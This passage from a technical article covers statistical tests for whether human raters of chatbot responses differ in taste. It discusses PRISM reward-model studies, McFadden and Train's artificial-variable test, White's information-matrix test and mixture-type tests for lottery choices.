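Answers within a conversation are also related. Using one comparison per conversation is safest, but it leaves only about five per rater. With 1,500 raters, the 65 and 55 percent groups would then raise Q by about 1.3 standard deviations.

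### Predicting a rater's later answers

Another test is whether a rater's earlier answers improve predictions of their held-out answers. The gain is the average of

log P(choice | pair, earlier answers) − log P(choice | pair)

In the example with 90 and 30 percent, earlier answers that revealed the rater's group would yield a gain of about 0.2. The baseline should also give the model earlier answers, but from a different rater. Otherwise, the gain might come only from learning more about what raters in general like.

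Eldagla and colleagues made this comparison using a pretrained reward model that represents each response as a list of 4,096 numbers. A rater's reward for a response is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the weights combine a part that all raters share with a personal deviation. They fitted this model to 1,029 PRISM raters, who had a median of 15 held-out comparisons each. They also fitted it to 200 raters from Community Alignment, a similar dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each.

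On both datasets, a rater's own weights predicted their held-out choices no better than another randomly chosen rater's weights did (the accuracy gain was about 0.00). In Community Alignment, removing all personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

They also held out 60 Community Alignment raters entirely and fitted only a personal deviation for each one. After five answers, accuracy was 65.4 percent, compared with 66.6 percent for the shared weights alone. After 50 answers it was 66.1 percent, still lower than with the shared weights alone.

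To test whether the method can detect differences between raters, Eldagla and colleagues planted opposite preferences for two groups of raters in the PRISM data. With 15 comparisons per rater, personal weights predicted about 88 percent of choices and shared weights 57 percent. But the planted signal was very strong, at half the typical distance between the vectors representing two responses. If responses differed equally in all 4,096 directions, a typical pair would differ in any one direction by only 1/64 of the typical distance. The test shows that the method can detect strong opposing preferences, but it could still miss mild ones, as the researchers acknowledge.

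Accuracy can also miss differences between raters. If one group chooses the longer response 65 percent of the time and another chooses it 55 percent of the time, both groups usually choose it, so a model fitted with a separate rate for each group predicts the same choices as the pooled model. Its average log-likelihood is only 0.005 higher.

Eldagla and colleagues also conclude that length does not predict preference in Community Alignment, where raters chose the longer response in 50.8 percent of held-out pairs. The average could be this close to 50 percent even if one group of raters likes long responses and another likes short ones. For a rater with 225 comparisons, the standard error of that rater's own share is about 3 points, so length-weighted residuals could show whether such groups exist.

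A predictive check is invalid if the data's formatting reveals which response was rejected. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected response but not the chosen one. The model could identify the rejected response by this punctuation, and accuracy fell from about 98 to 59 percent when they corrected the error. Comparing accuracy under a rater's own weights with accuracy under another rater's protects against such errors, because the brackets would raise both.

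### Gains in ratings and in choices

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, does find a gain from rater identities in PRISM, but mostly in predicting ratings. The method converts a shared reward model's score into a predicted rating for each person:

predicted rating = slope × reward + offset

The method pulls each rater's slope and offset towards the population average, more strongly for raters with few ratings. Across 1,394 raters, this reduced the typical error on held-out ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or by 8.6 percent. The reduction was still 7.6 percent when Raj fitted the method to earlier ratings and tested it on later ones, so the differences between raters lasted at least as long as the data collection.

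Adjusting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5 percent. An offset cancels when one person compares two responses, so most of this improvement is unrelated to which response people prefer. The model ranked 68.3 percent of pairs correctly both with and without the adjustment.

The log-loss on pairs fell by 5.7 percent, but the median change was near zero, so a minority of cases produced the improvement. Raj attributes the improvement to raters with unusual offsets, but offsets cancel within a pair, so differences in slope seem a more likely explanation.

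Kirk and colleagues tested personalization with real users. They trained one chatbot on the pooled PRISM preferences and another that also learned a code for each participant. Two years after the original study, 530 participants compared these two chatbots with an untuned model and one given a written description of the participant. Participants preferred the personalized chatbot's first response in 31.8 percent of trials, the pooled chatbot's in 28.5 percent, the untuned model's in 22.0 percent, and that of the model with the description in 17.7 percent.

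Most of the benefit therefore came from pooled training. The odds of choosing the personalized chatbot were about 12 percent higher than for the pooled one, with a p-value of 0.054 after correction for multiple tests. Participants also rated conversations with the personalized chatbot 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale, a statistically significant difference. No participant received a chatbot with someone else's code, so even this small advantage may reflect the different training method rather than information about the individual.

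The evidence from the Reddit summaries is weaker. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) sorted 21 raters into two clusters and trained a reward model for each. The two models were 53.2 and 52.7 percent accurate, compared with 52.1 percent for a single model. They don't report the single model's accuracy within each cluster, so one cluster may have had easier comparisons. Random clusters of the same size would have been a useful control.

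Training a separate model for each person does not solve the problem when data are scarce. *EXACT* (2026) tested this baseline on ten PRISM raters with about 20 pairs each, where accuracy ranged from 50 to 59 percent depending on the language model.

### Noise, position and topic

Even a real gain from a rater's history may not reflect taste. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who judges carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. If careful raters choose a response with probability p, this rater chooses it with probability

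ηp + (1 − η) / 2

Suppose everyone chooses the longer response 65 percent of the time when paying attention, but half the raters pay attention to only a third of the comparisons and choose at random on the rest. Those raters then choose the longer response 55 percent of the time. This is the same split that Q detected in the earlier example, although here all the raters share the same preference. Inattention can only move the rate towards 50 percent, so it could not produce the group that chose the longer response only 30 percent of the time.

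Weak preferences and noisy answers are even harder to separate, for the same reason that choices don't determine the scale of DPL's means and standard deviations. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, make this point about noise that varies between prompts, but it applies equally to raters. An analyst can estimate how closely each rater follows the pooled rewards, then use those estimates to recalculate the length-weighted residuals. If one rater's residuals are still correlated across pairs, general carelessness can't be the reason.

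In PRISM, differences of this kind seem more common than reversed preferences. Only one of Raj's 1,394 raters had a negative slope, meaning their ratings tended to fall as the reward model's score rose. Pulling slopes towards a positive average makes negative values rarer, and a single slope can't represent someone who differs from other raters only in their preference for response length. Still, together with the results of Eldagla and colleagues, this finding suggests that PRISM raters differ persistently in how they use the rating scale and perhaps in how closely they follow the shared ranking. Nobody has shown that they have opposing tastes that help predict their choices.

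A rater's habit of favoring one side is easier to test. If d is +1 for the left response in every comparison, Sⱼ measures rater j's preference for the left. Placing responses at random, as Kirk and colleagues did with their four chatbots, keeps such a habit from raising the length statistic on average.

Topics are a more serious problem because PRISM participants chose their own. Suppose one person asks about medication, another asks for jokes, and the pooled model underestimates how much everyone values caution in medical answers. The first person's residuals will make them look unusually fond of caution, even though the second person would judge the medical answers the same way.

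It is better to compare a rater's own history with that of someone who asked about similar topics, because a comparison with a random other rater would not expose this error. *Personal Salience* (2026) used such a control in a different task, predicting which passages people highlight in documents, and found that the apparent personal signal was largely thematic.

Kirk and colleagues note that even a pooled model can adapt to people through their prompts. The mixture model by Shen and colleagues does this explicitly, because its mixture weights depend on the prompt. Any improvement in its predictions may therefore reflect differences between topics, even if raters don't differ.

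### Searching through many groups

Analysts who don't know which raters differ may test many possible groups. If there are no real differences, 100 independent tests at the 5 percent level will produce five false findings on average, with a 99 percent chance of at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of these tests would need a p-value below 0.0005.

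Raters can be grouped by demographic characteristics. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency explained the PRISM raters' slopes and offsets. After a Bonferroni correction, only the link between gender and offset remained significant, and gender explained 1.8 percent of the variance in offsets.

Forming groups from the raters' own answers is riskier. Suppose 1,000 identical raters each make 15 comparisons, choosing the longer response with probability 60 percent. By chance, the 100 raters who chose it most often will have picked it about 82 percent of the time. They look like a distinct type, but on their next 15 comparisons they will average about 60 percent.

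The remedy is to define groups with one part of the data and test them with another. An analyst might use half the raters to choose a feature and cut-off, then apply that rule to the other half. The analyst should group the second half using their earlier answers and test those groups only on the later answers.

**Multicalibration** extends this approach to a large collection of groups, which may overlap. A model is multicalibrated if, within every sufficiently large group and at every level of prediction, the average prediction is close to the actual frequency. The usual algorithm finds a group and prediction level where the error is too large, corrects those predictions, and repeats until none remain. Because the search can fit noise, the analyst needs fresh comparisons to confirm the result.

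The model can apply these corrections only if it is given the rater's groups. Otherwise, it makes the same prediction for raters who choose the longer response 90 percent of the time and raters who choose it 30 percent of the time, and that prediction can't be accurate for both. A few earlier answers may be enough to tell them apart. A group defined as raters who chose the longer response in at least eight of their first ten comparisons would include about 93 percent of the first type and 0.2 percent of the second.

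## Vehicle choices in California: score and information-matrix tests

Checking a model rater by rater requires several answers from each person. An econometric test can work with one anonymous answer per person if the options differ in measured features by varying amounts. In *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, McFadden and Train (2000) applied it to a survey about electric and other alternative-fuel vehicles, which California was planning to require in order to reduce air pollution.

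### Curvature in pooled choices

Suppose raters compare responses that differ only in length, and let d be the difference in hundreds of words. Half the raters don't care about length. For the other half, the log-odds of choosing the longer response rise by 4 for every hundred words of difference, so the two groups have slopes of 0 and 4 in d.

At a difference of 1, the first group chooses the longer response 50 percent of the time and the second group 98.2 percent. The pooled share is 74.1 percent, or log-odds of 1.05. At a difference of 2, the second group chooses the longer response almost every time, but the first group still chooses at random, so the pooled share rises only to 75.0 percent, or log-odds of 1.10. If both groups had the same slope, the log-odds would have doubled to 2.10, a share of 89 percent.

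The pooled log-odds level off because raters with a strong taste can't choose the longer response more than 100 percent of the time. A formula for small differences between raters shows how much they level off. Let the slopes have mean β and variance v, and let p be the probability that a rater with the average slope chooses the longer response. Expanding each rater's probability around β gives a first-order term, which averages zero because the deviations from β do, and a second-order term, which remains:

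pooled share ≈ p + (v/2) d² p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

A small change in a probability changes the log-odds by that amount divided by p(1 − p), so

pooled log-odds ≈ βd + v · ½(1 − 2p)d²

If the longer response is more likely to be chosen, 1 − 2p is negative and the log-odds fall below the straight line βd. For example, if half the raters have a slope of 0.5 and half have a slope of 1.5, then β is 1 and v is 0.25. At a difference of 2, the formula gives log-odds of 1.62, compared with an exact value of 1.67 and 2 on the straight line. For slopes of 0 and 4, where v is 4, the formula is far too inaccurate, but it still correctly puts the log-odds below the line.

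### The artificial variable

An analyst can use the last formula to test whether slopes vary across raters. The analyst fits the pooled model, calculates ½(1 − 2p)d² for every pair, and refits the model with this number as an added feature. If all raters share one slope, the new feature's coefficient should be close to zero. If the slopes vary slightly, the coefficient estimates their variance.

McFadden and Train's version works for choices among any number of options. They start from the multinomial logit model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model by making each option's probability proportional to e^score. For feature t of option i, their artificial variable is

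z = ½ (x − x̄)²

where x is the option's value on that feature and x̄ is the average value among the options on offer, with the fitted probabilities as weights. For two options a and b, where a has probability p, the average is p·x(a) + (1 − p)·x(b). Option a differs from it by (1 − p)d and option b by −pd. The difference between their artificial variables is therefore ½[(1 − p)² − p²]d², which equals ½(1 − 2p)d².

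The table applies this to the population with slopes of 0 and 4, with 1,000 votes at each length difference. The best-fitting shared slope is 0.66.

| Length difference | Votes for the longer response | Votes predicted by one slope | Residual | Artificial variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 741 | 660 | +81 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 750 | 790 | −40 | −1.16 |

Multiplying each residual by its artificial variable and adding the products gives about 34. If all raters shared one slope, the sum would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 5.4, so 34 is about six standard deviations above the mean.

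Detecting milder heterogeneity requires much more data. With slopes of 0.5 and 1.5, the test would need about 4,500 votes at each of the two length differences for 80 percent power. If the analyst knew which rater gave each answer, a test based on the products of each rater's residuals would reach the same power with about 925 raters, each answering twice at a length difference of 2.

### Why even pairs carry no information

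When p is 0.5, the artificial variable is zero however much the responses differ. The logistic curve is straight at that point, so raters with steeper slopes raise the pooled share as much as raters with shallower slopes lower it. If half the raters have a slope of 2 and the other half −2, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if all the raters ignored length.

Very lopsided pairs are also less informative, because few votes go against the favourite. For a given feature difference, pairs are most informative when the favourite wins about 85 percent of the time.

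Opposed tastes can still be detected if another feature favors one response. Suppose one response is better written, which raises its log-odds by 2 for everyone, so it wins 88 percent of the time against a response of equal length. Now suppose it is also much longer, which adds 3 to the log-odds for half the raters and subtracts 3 for the other half. The average taste for length is zero, but the better-written response now wins only 63 percent of the time. Here p is not 0.5 and d is large, so the artificial variable for length is not zero.

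Offering more than two options can also reveal opposed tastes. Suppose raters choose among a short, a medium and a long response, and each step up in length changes the log-odds of choosing a response by +2 for half of the raters and −2 for the other half. The raters would split 50–50 on any pair of these responses, so a pooled model fitted to the pairs would predict that a third of them choose the medium response when offered all three. Only 12 percent would actually do so. A shared dislike of medium responses wouldn't explain this, because those responses would then also lose their pairwise comparisons. PRISM's opening turns contain choices of this kind, with up to four responses each.

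### The vehicle survey

McFadden and Train used a survey by Brownstone, Bunch, Golob and Ren in which 4,654 respondents each chose one of six hypothetical vehicles. The vehicles ran on petrol, methanol, compressed natural gas or electricity, and came in five sizes and six body types. They also differed in price, range, acceleration, top speed, pollution, luggage space, operating cost and the share of stations that could refuel or recharge them. The pooled model has 21 coefficients, a few of which let preferences vary with respondents' recorded characteristics. For example, electric power has a separate effect for people with some college education.

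Adding 12 artificial variables raised the log-likelihood from −7391.83 to −7356.61. Twice the increase is 70.4, which exceeds the 5 percent threshold of 21.0 for 12 degrees of freedom. If the pooled model were correct, a value this large would occur in fewer than one in a billion samples.

McFadden and Train fitted a mixed logit model in which six effects follow normal distributions across respondents. They chose the six effects whose artificial variables had coefficients larger than their standard errors. All six standard deviations were statistically significant. The table compares them with the square roots of the artificial variables' coefficients. The two sets of values should be similar if the variation is small.

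| Attribute | Coefficient of artificial variable (standard error) | Square root of coefficient | Standard deviation in mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | 4.22 (0.84) | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Electric | 2.35 (0.57) | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Natural gas | 1.24 (0.48) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Size | 21.58 (9.50) | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Station availability | 0.67 (0.38) | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Luggage space | 3.87 (3.46) | 2.0 | 7.6 |

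The artificial variables indicate much less variation than the mixed model does, except for natural gas. This is expected because the approximation behind them holds only for small variances, which also makes them more useful for detecting variation than for measuring it.

The artificial variables helped find a better model. Brownstone and Train had earlier fitted and compared many mixed models and chosen one with four varying effects, which had a log-likelihood of −7375.34. The artificial variables pointed to the same four effects plus operating cost and station availability, and the model with all six had a log-likelihood of −7358.93.

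The mixed model also changes some conclusions about the average respondent. The ratio of the luggage space effect to the price effect is 2.7 in the pooled model and 6.2 in the mixed model. The same ratio for range is about 1.9 in both.

Not all of the estimated variation can be taste. The effect of operating cost has a mean of −1.81 and a standard deviation of 4.45, so under a normal distribution about 34 percent of respondents would prefer to pay more per mile. McFadden and Train say the random effects in the earlier four-effect model seem large enough to reflect unrecorded similarities between vehicles as well as tastes. They also found other combinations of varying effects that fitted as well as their six or slightly better, and caution that omitted variables or interactions could be partly responsible. The data are public as *Mixed MNL models for discrete response (replication data)*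 (2000).

### White's information-matrix test

The artificial-variable test is closely related to a more general one. In 1982, Halbert White proposed the information-matrix test as a check on any model fitted by maximum likelihood. Let ℓ be the log-probability that the model gives to one observation, with ℓ′ and ℓ″ as its first and second derivatives with respect to a parameter β. If the model is correct, then at the true β

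average of (ℓ′)² + average of ℓ″ = 0

In *Tests for Neglected Heterogeneity in Moment Condition Models*, Hahn, Newey and Smith (2011) derive this equality by twice differentiating the sum of a model's probabilities, which always equals 1.

In the Bradley–Terry model, ℓ′ is (y − p)d, where y is 1 if the rater chose the first option and 0 otherwise, and ℓ″ is −p(1 − p)d². For pairs with the same p and d, the equality holds when the average squared residual is p(1 − p). If the model gives the first option an 80 percent chance, this average should be 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If raters choose the first option only 70 percent of the time, the average is 0.22.

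Chesher (1984), in *Testing for Neglected Heterogeneity*, showed that White's test is also a score test of whether a model's parameters vary between individuals. To see why, let f be the probability of one observation. Averaging f over slopes with a small variance v gives approximately f + (v/2)f″, so the log-likelihood rises with v at a rate of ½f″/f. By the rules of differentiation, f″/f equals (ℓ′)² + ℓ″, which is the quantity in White's equality. For a comparison, this gives

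½[(ℓ′)² + ℓ″] = ½d²[(y − p)² − p(1 − p)] = ½(1 − 2p)d² · (y − p)

The last step works because y is either 0 or 1. The result is the artificial variable multiplied by the residual, as in the example with 2,000 votes. White's full test also includes a term for every pair of features, and these terms can detect slopes that vary together.

The derivation uses the variance of the slopes rather than their standard deviation because, as Hahn and colleagues explain, the derivative with respect to the standard deviation is zero when there is no variation, whatever the data.

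Chesher also showed that the form of the test does not depend on how the parameters are distributed, so an analyst does not have to decide in advance whether raters fall into two types or vary continuously. *Testing for Homogeneity in Mixture Models* (Gu, Koenker and Volgushev, 2013) describes a broader family of such tests. In large samples, these tests are optimal for detecting small departures from homogeneity, but they may not be optimal for detecting large departures.

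### False alarms and low power

White's test can reject correct models far too often when it uses the usual chi-squared threshold. In simulations with 100 observations from a correct probit model, which uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one, White's original version of the test rejected the model 59 percent of the time at a nominal size of 5 percent. A version that is easier to compute rejected it 85 percent of the time.

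*The Information Matrix Test with Bootstrap-Based Covariance Matrix Estimation* (Dhaene and Hoorelbeke, 2002) gives several reasons, including that in small samples the sums in the test may not follow a normal distribution and the formulas for their variances are only approximations. In the paper's simulations of linear regression, four existing versions of the test made too many errors for practical use even with 1,000 observations. In many of its probit simulations, the easily computed form was less likely to reject a false model than a true one.

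The remedy is a parametric bootstrap, the kind of simulation suggested earlier for DPL's r². The analyst repeatedly simulates choices from the fitted pooled model, refits the model to them and recalculates the statistic. The analyst rejects the pooled model if the statistic from the real data exceeds 95 percent of the simulated ones.

In the simulations with 100 observations, bootstrap thresholds reduced the size of both forms to between 5 and 6 percent. Dhaene and Hoorelbeke instead use the artificial samples to estimate the variances of the sums. They find that 50 samples are enough for a powerful test, but also recommend bootstrap thresholds when there are few observations.

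In two simulations with 1,000 choices among three options, McFadden and Train's test rejected correct models 5.0 and 3.9 percent of the time, close to the nominal 5 percent. But it often missed real differences in taste. It rejected only 8.2 percent of the time when half the simulated people had a slope of −0.5 on one feature and half had 1.5, and 39.8 percent of the time when half cared only about one feature and half only about another. Failing to reject is therefore weak evidence that people share the same tastes, even with 1,000 choices.

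### Other causes of curvature

The vote shares of 74.1 and 75.0 percent came from a population in which half the raters had a slope of 0 and half a slope of 4. Identical raters with a slope of 4 who are inattentive half the time, and then choose at random, would produce exactly the same shares. So would identical raters who care about length for half the prompts and ignore it for the rest. With one anonymous answer per comparison, the test can show that slopes vary between comparisons, but not that they vary between people.

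Inattention is one way the link function, the curve that turns score differences into choice probabilities, can be wrong. Dhaene and Hoorelbeke note that the test for the probit model is sensitive to errors in this curve. Such an error can also hide heterogeneity. If choices follow the normal curve, doubling a score difference from 1 to 2 more than doubles the log-odds, from 1.67 to 3.76. A logistic model would then estimate a negative variance, which could cancel the effect of real differences between raters.

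Leaving curvature and interactions out of the scores causes similar problems. If people with long commutes care more about a vehicle's range, a model that omits this interaction will seem to have unobserved heterogeneity even though commuting distance is in the data. If all raters value the first hundred extra words in a response more than the second hundred, the log-odds level off even though the raters agree. Analysts can add squared features, and interactions between features and prompt type, before they calculate the artificial variables.

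Alternatively, raters may share the same tastes but differ in how noisily they follow them, which econometricians call scale heterogeneity. One example is the reliability factor that Liu and colleagues tie to recorded characteristics. If such a factor also varies for unrecorded reasons, the pooled log-odds level off. When responses differ in only one feature, a rater with a slope of 0 could be careless or indifferent to that feature.

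With several features, the two explanations make different predictions. Suppose the pooled model gives the favourite an 88 percent chance in each of two pairs, one with responses of equal length and the other with responses of very different lengths. If raters differ only in noise, the favourite's share will fall short of 88 percent by the same amount in both pairs, but if they differ in their taste for length, it will fall further short in the second. To separate the explanations, an analyst can add an artificial variable for noise, ½(1 − 2p)L², where L is the fitted log-odds, and check whether the variable for length still improves the fit.

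Differences in noise alone are unlikely to explain the vehicle choices, because they would make each attribute's variance proportional to the square of its average effect. Given the result for operating cost, the artificial variable for range should then have a coefficient of about 0.8, but the estimate is −0.03, with a standard error of 0.06. This comparison is rough because differences in noise also make the slopes vary together, and McFadden and Train's 12 variables do not allow for that.

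### Applying the test to a reward model

The studies of chatbot preferences in the preceding sections used other diagnostics, such as learned score distributions and predictions of held-out answers. To apply the artificial-variable test to a reward model, an analyst would need a list of features in which two responses can differ. Liu and colleagues note that the analyst can get these features by removing the last layer of a pretrained network and using the outputs of what remains. The reward is then a weighted sum of known feature values, as in the vehicle model.

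The difficulty is the number of features. The reward model that Eldagla and colleagues used has 4,096, which would mean 4,096 artificial variables, or about 8.4 million terms in White's full test. Stomberg and White report in *Bootstrapping the Information Matrix Test* that high dimensionality contributes to the test's size distortions.

A practical version would use fresh comparisons and a small Bradley–Terry model. Its features could be the reward model's predicted log-odds and a few differences chosen in advance, such as length, formatting and whether a response refuses the request. The analyst would add squared terms and prompt interactions, then test the artificial variables. A bootstrap would take little compute, because each repetition would refit the small model and not the network.

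In Community Alignment, longer responses win only about half of their comparisons, so pairs in which only length matters would provide almost no evidence of differing tastes for length. But an analyst can use the reward model to find pairs with a clear favourite based on other qualities. Among pairs where the model gives the favourite an 85 percent chance of winning, differing tastes for length would make the favourite win less often as the difference in length grows, whichever response is longer. An analyst could look for this pattern even in HH-RLHF, which has one anonymous label per pair. The reward model might just be less accurate when lengths are very different, so the analyst would need to check whether the pattern persists with a more accurate model.

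## Choices between lotteries: testing how many types there are

The artificial-variable test can detect that tastes vary, but a significant result doesn't show whether people fall into a few types or differ only by degree. A developer who wants to train a separate model for each type needs to know which is true. Economists who study choices between lotteries have tried to count the types.

Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010), in *Risk and Rationality*, report two main types of participants across three experiments. About 80 percent behaved as prospect theory predicts, giving small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The other 20 percent weighted probabilities almost linearly and essentially chose whatever paid more on average.

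### The experiments and the mixture model

Two of the experiments took place in Zurich and one in Beijing, with 448 participants in all and real money at stake. Participants compared each lottery with a series of sure amounts. The amount at which a participant switched between the lottery and the sure payment is the lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure payment that person considers as good as the lottery. Each person gave about 50 certainty equivalents in Zurich in 2003, about 40 in Zurich in 2006, and 28 in Beijing.

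The model replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = δp^γ / [ δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ ]

If γ and δ are both 1, the weight equals the probability. A smaller γ flattens the curve, and a larger δ raises it. Fitting a single type to everyone in the 2003 Zurich data gives γ = 0.48 and δ = 0.87 for gains. A 10 percent chance of winning then counts as 23 percent, and a 90 percent chance as 71 percent. A third parameter describes how the value of money grows with the amount. Each type has six parameters, three for gains and three for losses.

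In the *Supplement to "Risk and Rationality"* (2010), the log-likelihood for several types is

log L = Σᵢ log Σ_c π_c f(answers of person i | θ_c, ξᵢ)

where π_c is the share of type c, θ_c contains its six parameters, and ξᵢ measures how erratic person i's answers are. The function f multiplies the probability densities of all the answers from one person, so each person has one type throughout the experiment. This is an assumption. Conte, Hey and Moffatt, in *Mixture Models of Choice under Risk*, note that risky choices vary within individuals as well as between them. If people switched rules from one lottery to the next, a model that allowed a different type for each answer would fit better, but its mixture components would not be groups of people.

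Bruhin and colleagues fit the model with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The first uses the current parameters to calculate the probability that each person belongs to each type:

τ_ic = π_c f(answers of i | θ_c, ξᵢ) / Σ_m π_m f(answers of i | θ_m, ξᵢ)

The second step sets each type's share to the average of these probabilities, then refits the parameters with each person weighted by τ. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum, where small changes to the parameters worsen the fit even though a better fit exists elsewhere. To avoid this in the 2003 Zurich data, Bruhin and colleagues used a version that sometimes jumps to a different region of the parameter space.

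The final model assigns nearly everyone to one of its two types with a probability close to 1. Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2007), in an earlier version of *Risk and Rationality*, describe this as low entropy. It shows that people can be classified clearly into the two types, but not that two is the right number of types.

### Why the ordinary likelihood-ratio test fails

The obvious choice is a likelihood-ratio test of one type against two. In the lottery model, the second type adds seven parameters (its six parameters and its share), so an ordinary test would reject one type if the statistic exceeded 14.1, the 5 percent threshold for seven degrees of freedom. This threshold has no justification here. Hao and Kasahara (2023), in *Testing the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Normal Regression Models*, explain the problem with a two-type model:

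(1 − λ) f(x | θ₁) + λ f(x | θ₂)

If there is only one type, the two-type model can describe it in two ways. Either the second type has a share of zero and θ₂ can take any value, or the two types are identical and λ can take any value. The chi-squared distribution requires estimates to settle around a single true value inside the range of possible values. Here, infinitely many values are true, and when the share is zero they lie on the boundary, as the rater variance did for the Vienna students.

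The freedom to choose θ₂ turns the test into a search. When λ is close to zero, adding a second type changes the log-likelihood at the rate

Σᵢ [ f(xᵢ | θ₂) / f(xᵢ | θ₁) − 1 ]

In a one-type population, this sum averages zero for any fixed θ₂, but the fitting procedure selects the θ₂ that best fits the data. The more values it searches, the larger the statistic tends to be by chance.

Gu and colleagues give the limiting distribution for large samples. Let η be any distribution of parameter values across people, and let Z(η) be the corresponding sum divided by its standard deviation. If the model has one parameter, then

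2 (log L_mixture − log L_one type) → max over η of [ max(Z(η), 0) ]² − Y²

Each Z(η) is standard normal, and the different Z(η) are correlated. The formula replaces negative values with zero because a type can't have a negative share. Y is also standard normal, and Y² is the improvement from adjusting one type's parameter.

For normally distributed measurements with a standard deviation of 1, Gu and colleagues reduce this to

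max over η of [ max( Σ Y_k κ_k / √k!, 0 ) ]² / Σ κ_k² / k!

with both sums starting at k = 2. The Y_k are independent standard normal variables, and κ_k is the average of μ^k when the means μ follow η. If the means can differ only slightly, the term with k = 2 dominates and the 5 percent threshold is close to 2.71, as in the test of a single rater variance. A wider range brings in more terms and raises the threshold. With no limit on the range, the statistic grows indefinitely as the sample grows.

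Votes are easier to handle because a probability must lie between 0 and 1. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2019), in *Testing the Order of Multivariate Normal Mixture Models*, credit Chernoff and Lander, among others, with deriving the limiting distribution for binomial mixtures. If each rater answers m similar comparisons and the analyst counts how often each rater chooses the concise response, the formula has the same form, but the sums stop at k = m and √[m! / (k!(m − k)!)] replaces 1/√k!. The κ_k become averages of powers of (p − p̄) / √[p̄(1 − p̄)], where p is a rater's chance of choosing the concise response.

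With one answer per rater, no terms remain and the statistic is always zero, so anonymous single votes cannot reveal types. With two answers, only the k = 2 term remains and the threshold is exactly 2.71. With three answers and an average preference of 50 percent, the threshold rises to about 3.82.

### The parametric bootstrap

The most general remedy is the parametric bootstrap, which also corrects the size of White's test. To test for a second type, the analyst simulates answers from the fitted one-type model, then fits one-type and two-type models to each simulated dataset to see how large the likelihood-ratio statistic becomes by chance.

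The same procedure can test two types against three, using artificial answers simulated from the fitted two-type model. Kasahara and Shimotsu prove that the procedure is valid for testing M types against M + 1 in multivariate normal mixtures. To estimate the number of types, an analyst can start with one and add types until the test no longer rejects. Hao and Kasahara use their own tests in this way and find in simulations that this gives the correct number more often than the standard information criteria do.

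Local maxima can distort a bootstrap test. If the analyst searches thoroughly for the best two-type fit to the real data but uses a quick routine for the simulated data, the simulated statistics will be too small and the test will reject too often. The analyst should therefore use the same number of random starting points for every dataset.

### The penalised EM test

The EM test keeps the second type's share away from zero, so the second type always has some influence on the fit. Chen and Li (2009), in *Hypothesis Test for Normal Mixture Models*, carry it out as follows:

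1. Choose a few starting shares, such as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.
2. Add a penalty of log(1 − |1 − 2λ|) to the log-likelihood. It is zero at a share of 0.5 and tends to minus infinity as the share approaches 0 or 1. A second penalty prevents the estimated variance from becoming too small.
3. Hold the share at one of the starting values and find the best values for the other parameters.
4. Run one round of the EM algorithm, which moves the share towards a value that fits better.
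5. Double the improvement in penalised log-likelihood over one type. Repeat for the other starting shares and take the largest result.

Because the algorithm runs for only a fixed number of rounds, the share can't drift to the boundary and the limiting distribution is simple. If the types have the same unknown variance, the probability that the statistic is at most x approaches

F(x − Δ) [ 0.5 + 0.5 F(x) ]

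where F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. With the three starting shares above, Δ is −1.02 and the 5 percent threshold is about 3.9. If the variances can differ, the limit is a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the threshold is 5.99. In simulations of the equal-variance test with samples of 100 and 200, this version rejected a true one-type model 5.1 and 5.0 percent of the time.

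The EM test is more powerful than an earlier penalised test when the types have similar shares, but less powerful when one type is rare. Using smaller starting shares, such as 0.01 to 0.1, largely corrects this weakness. *Homogeneity testing under finite location-scale mixtures* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2018) extends the EM test to other distributions, including the logistic, but the limiting distribution is then more complicated and the analyst must find the threshold numerically.

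These versions of the test are for measurements, such as certainty equivalents, rather than votes. With only one measurement per person, a mixture of similar types looks much like one type with a larger variance. Hao and Kasahara show that repeated measurements remove this confusion. They still need a penalty to stop a type's variance from shrinking towards zero when the type concentrates on a few people whose measurements happen to lie close together.

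### The nonparametric likelihood-ratio test

Gu and colleagues compare one type with every possible distribution of types, including continuous ones. For votes, an analyst might choose 300 possible values of a rater's taste for length, calculate the probability of each rater's answers at each value, and find the share of raters at each value that maximises the total likelihood. Because only the shares vary, any local maximum is also the global maximum. Typical problems with 200 observations and 300 values take less than a second.

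The table shows their simulated 5 percent thresholds for normal measurements with a standard deviation of 1. The last column comes from the limiting distribution.

| Allowed range of means | 100 observations | 1,000 observations | 10,000 observations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 3.07 | 3.73 | 3.61 | 3.95 |
| −2 to 2 | 3.70 | 4.95 | 4.45 | 5.37 |
| −3 to 3 | 3.97 | 5.44 | 4.72 | 6.87 |
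| −4 to 4 | 4.06 | 5.56 | 4.97 | 8.32 |

The limit is a poor approximation even with 10,000 observations. With 100 observations and the widest range, a test with a threshold of 8.32 would reject a true one-type model about 1 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, so it would miss real differences. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend bootstrap thresholds, which they prove are valid in large samples.

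This test indicates only whether there is more than one type. It works best with one or two parameters, because a grid with ten values for each of the six lottery parameters would have a million points.

### Universal inference

Larry Wasserman, Aaditya Ramdas and Sivaraman Balakrishnan proposed a method in 2020 that needs neither a limiting distribution nor simulation. The analyst randomly splits the raters into two halves, fits the two-type model to the first half, and fits the one-type model to the second half. The statistic compares both models on the second half:

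U = L(two types, fitted to the first half) / L(one type, fitted to the second half)

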